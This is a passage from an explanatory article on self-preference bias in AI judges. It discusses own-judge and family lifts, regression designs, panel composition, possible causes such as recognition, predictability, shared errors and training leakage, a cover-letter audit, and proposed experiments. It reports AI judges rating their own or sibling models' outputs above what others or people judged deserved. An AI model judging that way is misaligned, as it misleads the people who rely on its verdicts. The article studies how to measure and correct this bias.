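This lift also slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers, because ranks are zero-sum. If every judge moves its own answer up by t places, it pushes each of the other seven down by t/7 on average. The lift is then 8t/7, so a lift of 1.22 places means that a typical judge moved its own answer up by about 1.07.

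The Qwen results could also come from careless ranking. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own in place 4.5 on average. If Qwen 3.5 122B ranked the answers to a third of the questions at random and agreed with the other judges on the rest, it would put its own answers at about 5.9, which matches the observed result. Careless ranking can't explain Sol's result, because random ranking would have left Sol's answers near the middle.

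A second experiment makes carelessness a less likely explanation for Qwen as well. The eight models held 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its lift fell much less, from 0.62 places to 0.41. Random ranking would have lowered Qwen's own place when its conversations were the best in the group, so the lift of 0.62 at two turns suggests a real preference. The average lift across all eight judges stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 places at every length.

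Several other explanations also failed to account for the effect on the clinical questions. When judges had no list of scoring criteria, the average lift was 1.26 places. It was positive in every medical specialty, from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. Revealing the authors' names barely changed the average lift, and only Opus showed a reduction that remained significant after correction for testing eight judges.

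A lift shows that a judge disagrees with the others about its own work, but not which judge is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the clinical merit of Sol's answers remains unsettled.

### Own model or own family?

Each developer supplied two models, so every answer was judged by the model that wrote it, that model's sibling and six models from other families. The 1.27-place lift that answers received from judges in their own family combines the rankings of the model that wrote the answer with those of its sibling.

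Combining it with the own-model lift gives a rough estimate for each. Let s be how many places higher the author puts an answer than the six unrelated judges do, and let f be the same figure for the sibling. The own-model lift compares the author with the other seven judges, one of which is the sibling, so

s − f/7 = 1.22

The family figure averages the author and the sibling, so

(s + f) ÷ 2 = 1.27

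Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. On average, a sibling model ranked an answer more than one place higher than unrelated judges did, and the model that wrote it ranked it only about a quarter of a place higher than the sibling did.

These averages still don't separate the effect of being the author from the effect of belonging to the same family. The extra quarter of a place has no published margin of error, and it may vary widely between judges. With only one sibling per model, the auditor can't tell whether a result reflects the whole family or one pair of models that happen to be alike. Ansari and colleagues suggest using more models per family and collecting several answers from each model. An auditor could then compare the author's verdict with those of several siblings on the same text.

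### Regressions for scores and incomplete panels

A regression can make the same comparison when judges give marks, or when some families write texts but supply no judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's marks to measure quality and gave self-preference and family preference separate terms:

judge's mark = constant + judge's generosity + slope × human mark + self-preference + family preference + effect of the criterion

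The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own texts, and the family term only to texts by its siblings. Each judge has its own slope, which measures how strongly it responds to quality. This helps with indifferent judges, because a judge that gives everything similar marks will have a slope near zero. For example, if a judge's slope is 0.8 and its self-preference is 0.25, and two texts both have a human mark of 0.5, the regression predicts 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65 for the judge's own text and 0.40 for an unrelated one (ignoring the other terms).

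Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers to 596 prompts from nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models. Three trained people and all nine models marked each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and factual accuracy. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the human marks justified. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models in their families.

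Errors in the human marks could account for part of this pattern. Suppose a strong model's answers are 0.2 better than average and its judge's true slope is 0.8, so the judge should score them 0.16 higher for quality. If noise in the human marks halves the estimated slope to 0.4, the regression attributes only 0.08 to quality and the other 0.08 to self-preference. The same error makes a weak model look self-critical. That fits the positive results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative one for Llama 3 8B, but not the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also relatively weak. The three people all gave the same mark 81% of the time, but most marks were high, and agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

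A regression can instead give each writing model its own quality term and estimate it from all the judges' verdicts, as the crossed design does. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of how AI models handle requests that put children at risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged their own and other models' responses as acceptable or unacceptable. A plain comparison of failure rates showed no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family. But GPT-5.4's responses failed far more often than the other models', so GPT-5.4 could judge them leniently and still fail them more often than anyone else's, which is also how Yi's judge came to look impartial.

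The regression covered 7,489 verdicts on five models' responses and controlled for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. The coefficient for judging one's own family was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by e^−0.350 ≈ 0.70. If unrelated judges failed 30% of a model's responses, a judge from the same family would fail about 23%. The only same-family cases among the five models were the three judges marking their own responses, so the coefficient measures self-preference, although Krishna-Kumar and colleagues describe it as leniency towards the judge's family. It is an average for the three judges, so it doesn't show whether all of them were lenient.

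*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more general set of Bayesian regressions, which work with either marks or pairwise choices. They jointly estimate how good the tested models are and how biased the judges are, so the auditor can correct the ranking of models as well as report the bias.

### Favouritism that every judge shares

Crossing judges with candidates reveals only how the judges differ. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the error inflates the apparent quality of candidates that give such answers, and it cancels when the auditor compares judges. A panel's scores could therefore be badly wrong even if they show no own-judge lift.

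For example, all five AI judges in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues preferred AI-written text, and Žatuchin found little or no extra preference for a judge's own descriptions. Comparing the AI judges only with one another would therefore have missed a gap of more than 40 points between AI and human judges on GPT-4's product descriptions.

Adding people as another judge and human writing as another candidate would reveal the gap. But if the auditor treats AI models as one group and people as the other, there are again only two groups, so the comparison gives the sum of their biases. AI judges may overrate AI writing, people may underrate it, or both. Hiding who wrote each text prevents people from reacting to a label, but they may still prefer a familiar human style. For tasks with right answers, an answer key can settle the question. For a product description, the auditor has to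 decide whose opinion counts, and a seller would probably choose the customers'.

A partly shared bias also distorts the lift. Suppose that two of three outside judges were trained on the candidate model's answers and favour its texts by 6 points, while its own judge favours them by 9. The outside average rises by 4 points, so the apparent lift is 5 points instead of 9. The auditor needs to know about shared training data as well as shared brands when deciding which judges count as outsiders.

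### Who sits on the panel

Many evaluations combine the verdicts of several judges, so their results depend on which families the judges come from. Awuni and colleagues used the balanced panel of four families as a reference and then changed its membership. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from the reference (interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

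Family preference probably explains only a small part of that figure. If one judge in a panel of three favored its own family by 5 points, averaging the verdicts would raise that family's support by less than 2 points. Changing the membership also changes which qualities the panel favors and the random errors it makes. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A panel made up only of Gemma judges disagreed with the reference in 58.3% of comparisons, but the Gemma judge mostly chose whichever text came first.

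Even a small family preference can matter when candidates are close. In a snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, the typical gap between adjacent models was about 1.1 percentage points. The average lift of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps. The lift and the ranking's win rates are different quantities, so this doesn't mean that family preference would reorder the list.

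Excluding judges from both candidates' families is the simplest protection when enough other judges are available. Including one judge from each candidate's family also works if the two favor their own families equally, because their biases cancel. If the biases are unequal, as estimated for Gemma and Llama, they cancel only partially. With a single judge, nothing offsets the bias. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most common judges in medical AI evaluations, and the two OpenAI judges in their study had the largest lifts.

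Unequal weights can also give one family most of the influence. The child-safety test gives 70% of the weight to Claude Opus 4.6, 25% to GPT-5.4 and 5% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these weights because this weighting agreed best with human annotators, but two Claude models then had the lowest failure rates. So they repeated the ranking with equal weights and with Opus removed. Opus 4.6's failure rate was still relatively low, and GPT-5.4's was still relatively high.

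## Deciding whether the remaining preference is bias

An auditor may match the texts on quality, show them in both orders and compare the judge with judges outside its family, and still find that the judge favours its own family's writing. The auditor must then decide whether to call that preference bias. Unlike an employer's standards and an applicant's résumé, an AI judge's standards and its family's texts come from the same training, so matching cannot separate them.

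Developers first train a language model to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. They then have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. The model learns to write in the style that earned high ratings, and the same weights produce its verdicts when it works as a judge. A sibling model with similar training will have learned much the same style and taste.

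An AI judge may prefer answers from a model that shares its origin because the answers are better, which makes the preference well founded, or because their phrasing is familiar, which makes it unfair. The quality of the answers is certainly part of the explanation. Across the eleven judges tested by Chen, Wei and colleagues, accuracy at answering questions correlated with accuracy at judging answers, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

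### Does the judge recognise its own work?

An early explanation was that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small number of examples, which made the models good at picking out their own summaries. They also varied the fine-tuning task to produce different degrees of self-recognition, and found that self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. This is better evidence for the explanation than an observed correlation, though fine-tuning may change other abilities too.

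Pombal and colleagues later asked nine open-weight judges whether each text was their own work. On programming tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The gap was smaller on medical answers (1.01 and 0.78), and on simple instructions it could have been due to chance (1.16 and 1.09). These figures don't show whether a judge passes a program because it recognises the program as its own, or labels it as its own because the program looks correct.

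Recognition isn't necessary, either. The judges in the preference-leakage experiment favoured models trained on their answers without being able to identify those models' texts.

### Does the judge favour predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation: judges favour any text that they find easy to predict, and their own text is usually the easiest. They measured this with perplexity:

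perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most of the six judges preferred low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the tendency was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own text. Self-preference in those judges could therefore be a side effect of a general preference for familiar text.

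The six judges were small models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the strongest self-preference of the eight in their study. They did find that several Llama models also reacted more strongly to perplexity than people did.

Awuni and colleagues extended the test to model families. With controls for quality, style and length, their coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.299, which multiplies a text's odds of winning by e^0.299 ≈ 1.35. When they added a measure of how much more predictable the judge found one text than the other, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

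### Why 61% is not a causal share

Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of family preference, partly because coefficients in this kind of regression can change even when the added variable explains none of the family effect.

In an invented example, a family's texts win 10% of the time with an outside judge on half the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. The family's own judge multiplies the odds of winning by 4 on every question, which raises the win rates to 31% and 97%. Across all questions, the win rate rises from 50% to 64%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.8. A regression that ignores question type gives a coefficient of 0.58, and one that includes it gives 1.39. Including question type more than doubles the coefficient, although both judges saw the same mix of questions. Here the distortion makes the coefficient larger, so the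 true share could be above 61% as well as below it.

A common cause is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer trains two siblings on answers that open with a one-sentence summary. Both learn to expect that opening, and both learn to rate it highly. Predictability would then go along with favourable verdicts without causing them. Predictability may also reflect merit, since a well-organised explanation is both easier to follow and easier to predict. (The measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer, which adds some uncertainty of its own.)

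Pombal and colleagues found evidence that predictability does not fully explain self-preference. They compared only texts in the quarter that each judge found most predictable. If predictability were the whole explanation, the self-preference ratio should have fallen to about 1. It did for simple instructions (0.94) and medical answers (1.03), but for programming tests it was still 1.48, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61. This matching is rough, because a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter.

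Across all twelve judges, the programming ratio also varied with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, so some of this difference may be due to difficulty rather than favour.

### Does the judge make the same mistakes?

A judge can also favour a text because it shares the author's false beliefs. If both think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge will mark that answer correct however the author words it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens between models of different brands.

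They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. An older measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and by using the probability that each model gives to every option.

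The researchers took 8,707 questions that made sense with or without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and Llama 51%.

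The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so accuracy explains some of this correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the nine correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The control isn't perfect, because a model may be better at multiple-choice questions than at free-text ones.

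When a judge makes the same mistakes as some authors, it gives those authors undeserved marks even if it doesn't favor them. Shared mistakes also affect the choice of outside judges. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a judge from another company may be less independent than it seems.

### Did the author learn from the judge?

The preference-leakage experiment by Li and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that training can create favour, because the students started out identical and differed only in their teacher. The researchers chose base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid any habits picked up from other models. The scores below average two sets of test questions:

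| Teachers, who were also the judges | Leakage score, Mistral 7B students | Leakage score, Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Learning from the judge gave a student a large advantage in four of the six cases and almost none in the other two. Both teacher pairs with high scores include Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama reward similar features, so neither would favor its own student much.

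In further tests with the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 series, the smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the surface features that recur in the teacher's answers, such as formatting. If the judges had been rewarding knowledge passed on by the teacher, larger students should have gained at least as much. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training also influence self-preference.

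These explanations can all be true together. Training a model on the judge's answers would make the model's text more predictable to the judge, pass on some of the judge's mistakes and perhaps make the text easier to recognise.

### Eleven writers and nine judges

In their November 2026 cover-letter audit, Pagan and colleagues looked for the cause of the preference in measurable features of style. Eleven writers produced 5,500 letters for ten jobs with 50 candidates each. Two of the writers, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, did not judge letters and represented applicants who run a free model on their own laptop.

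The judges scored the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together, four times each. That required 18,000 evaluations of CVs and 198,000 for each of the other two conditions, or 414,000 in total. The judges largely agreed on a ranking of writers. Some of the results were:

| Writer | Letter alone: points above or below average | Letter with CV: share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | 56% |
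| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.53 | 36% |

The contests exclude every judge that wrote one of the two letters, so self-preference can't explain the last column. The two free models came last, but both were also very small, so the audit can't separate the effect of size from the effect of running locally.

To measure the effect on shortlists, the researchers had each judge rank the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters by one model and the rest letters by another, and counted how many weaker candidates moved into the top half. Even when everyone used the same writer, about 8.2% of the strong candidates lost their places. In the worst pairing, where strong candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, an additional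 7.3% lost theirs, or 1.8 candidates out of 25. With the most affected judge, the figure reached 3.2 candidates. These are the extremes among 110 pairings, so a typical pairing would displace fewer.

### Removing the writer's general standing

The self-preference figures in this audit include how well judges rate each writer in general. To find the extra favour a judge shows its own writing, we need to subtract the outside judges' average, as in the own-judge lift.

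Pagan and colleagues don't say whether the published average for each writer includes the writer's own judge. They include it in a related regression and exclude it from the contests. The choice makes little difference here. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, and the published average for those letters was +0.10. If that average covers all nine judges, the other eight averaged (9 × 0.10 − 0.22) ÷ 8 = 0.085, which leaves a remaining preference of about 0.13. If it already excludes DeepSeek, the remaining preference is 0.12.

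| Judge, with the CV visible | Published self-preference | Average for that writer | Extra favour, if the average includes the judge | Extra favour, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Most of Gemini's apparent self-preference disappears, while more than half of DeepSeek's remains. The true figures could be slightly higher because the outside judges include models related to each one tested. All the figures are small on a ten-point scale.

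### What the style features explain

Pagan and colleagues then measured twenty features of each letter, including length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. They argue that a hidden "writer fingerprint" could explain little beyond these features. The job, the judge's own score for the CV and the judge's strictness together explained 90.6% of the variation in scores when the judges saw both the CV and the letter. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the style features instead raised it to 91.0%.

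The two final figures look almost identical mainly because both start from 90.6%, and writer identity and style each added less than half a percentage point. When judges saw only the letter, the starting figure was 66.9%, which left more to explain. Writer identity raised it to 69.5% and style to 70.6%.

Equal gains don't prove that style features and writer identity explain the same thing. Style also differs between letters by the same model, so style features could produce the same gain as writer identity by explaining other variation. Adding writer identity to a regression that already includes the style features would test this. If the features covered everything that identity explains, there would be no further gain.

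A bigger limitation for studying self-preference is that the regression gives each writer a single effect, shared by all nine judges. It can explain why judges in general favor Gemini's letters, but not why DeepSeek favors DeepSeek's letters more than other judges do. Explaining that would require a separate effect for each combination of judge and writer.

Another part of the analysis comes closer, because it estimates each judge's taste separately. When judges saw only the letter, the feature they rewarded most was similarity to the job advertisement. This was also the most distinctive feature of GPT-4o-mini's letters, which were 0.59 standard deviations above average on it. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini rewarded the feature less than average, giving 0.60 points per standard deviation when the average judge gave 0.83. It therefore gave its own letters about 0.59 × 0.60 = 0.35 points for the feature.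 This was the largest such contribution that any judge gave itself, which looks like self-preference, but the average judge would have given the same letters 0.49 points.

### A standard or favouritism?

If further work showed that measurable style accounts for all of a judge's extra favour, some would say that the judge has a standard rather than a bias. Every judge has to prefer something, and a preference for readable text benefits anyone who writes readably. The style may also have come from people's ratings. A preference traceable to visible features is also easier to correct, which Pagan and colleagues see as grounds for cautious optimism.

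The opposing view is that a standard can be biased if it departs from what users value. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-turbo listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, then gave a similar list. The human rater preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither list contained an obvious error, so the verdict depended on GPT-4's learned habit of explaining first, which this rater didn't want.

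A standard can also reward the choice of tool. The candidates in the cover-letter audit had the same CVs whichever model wrote for them, so a higher score revealed nothing new about their abilities. Similarity to the advertisement is an especially doubtful merit, because the letters for weaker candidates leaned further towards the advertisement's wording and away from the CV. The most rewarded feature may partly have helped letters cover for a poor match. (Letters for well-matched candidates also resemble the advertisement naturally, so some of the reward was probably deserved.)

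Whether the remaining preference is bias depends largely on what the text is for. Someone who asks a medical question wants a good answer, so if patients understand a certain layout better, a judge should reward it even when models from its own family use it most. An employer reads a cover letter to learn about the applicant, so a letter that is better only because the applicant used a better tool is misleading, even if every reader agrees that it is better written.

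Even a slight preference for a style can matter when developers use a model's verdicts to train the same model, because each round rewards the style again and the preference can grow. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training go wrong sooner.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law makes a useful distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, such as rejecting an applicant for having a Black-sounding name. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it excludes one group more often and isn't necessary for the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than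 white applicants, and the company hadn't shown that they measured ability to do the work.

Suppose a judge adds 5 points out of 100 to any text with headings. Its own family uses headings in 80% of texts and a rival in 40%. The judge's family gains 4 points on average and the rival gains 2, a gap of 2 points without any disparate treatment. Whether the gap is fair depends on how much readers value headings:

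| What headings are worth to readers | Deserved gap | Undeserved gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2.0 |

If the judge added 5 points for headings in its own family's texts and 2 points for the same headings in other texts, that would be disparate treatment. Auditors can look for it by comparing texts that have the same style but different authors. They can also test for it by telling the judge who wrote each text, although the effect of labels is a poor guide to how the judge scores unlabeled texts.

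Explanations based on style and predictability mostly describe disparate impact, while favour that depends on a judge recognising its own output is closer to disparate treatment. The legal comparison is limited because the law protects people from discrimination by race or sex, but not by which writing tool they use. However, Pagan and colleagues point out that applicants who can't pay for a writing tool are more likely to be poor.

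Wataoka and colleagues use two definitions from research on fair algorithms that make a similar distinction. Demographic parity requires a judge to choose its own texts and other texts equally often, whatever their quality. Equal opportunity, which Xu and colleagues applied to résumé summaries, requires a judge to agree with people equally often, whoever wrote the text they prefer. GPT-4 failed this second test by 52 points. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960 pairs), but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's (118 of 278). This gap shows that GPT-4 favoured its own answers relative to people's preferences, but not whether recognition, style or honest error was responsible.

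### Varying predictability with quality fixed

Awuni and colleagues propose making a text more or less predictable to the judge while keeping its quality the same. This is the experiment that would best separate these explanations, and an auditor could run it.

1. Collect texts by the judge's family and by an unrelated family, matched on quality.
2. Have people, or a model from a third family, reword each text several times without changing the facts, their order or the layout. The judge's own family shouldn't do this, because it would become a co-author.
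3. Measure how predictable the judge finds each version, and keep one familiar and one unfamiliar version of every text.
4. Ask readers who don't know the authors to compare the two versions, and drop any text for which they prefer one.
5. Have the judge compare each version with an equally good text by another unrelated model, in both orders.

Unfamiliar wording can easily become awkward, and readers may miss small differences. To help with this, the auditor can add a second judge from another family and choose versions so that wording familiar to one judge is unfamiliar to the other. If the two judges prefer opposite versions, awkwardness can't be the reason.

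The invented win rates below show what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Own family, familiar | Own family, unfamiliar | Unrelated family, familiar | Unrelated family, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only predictability matters | 56% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Only family matters | 56% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Both matter | 59% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| Neither matters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

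In the first row, the judge treats both families alike but gives familiar wording 6 points more than readers think it deserves. This is disparate-impact bias, and it favours the judge's family because that family's texts are usually more familiar. In the second row, the judge responds to something that rewording doesn't change, such as the choice of facts or the layout. The last row would suggest that predictability was only correlated with the real cause in earlier studies, or that the rewording removed it.

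An auditor with an open-weight judge could also keep the texts the same and change the judge. Further training on an unrelated model family's writing, without any ratings, would make that family's texts more predictable to the judge. If the judge then favoured those texts more than before, their quality couldn't be the reason, because they wouldn't have changed. A second copy of the judge, trained on an equal amount of other text, would show how much any further training shifts the verdicts. For closed models, auditors often can't get the probabilities that either version of the experiment needs, so the companies that make those models are in the best position to run it.
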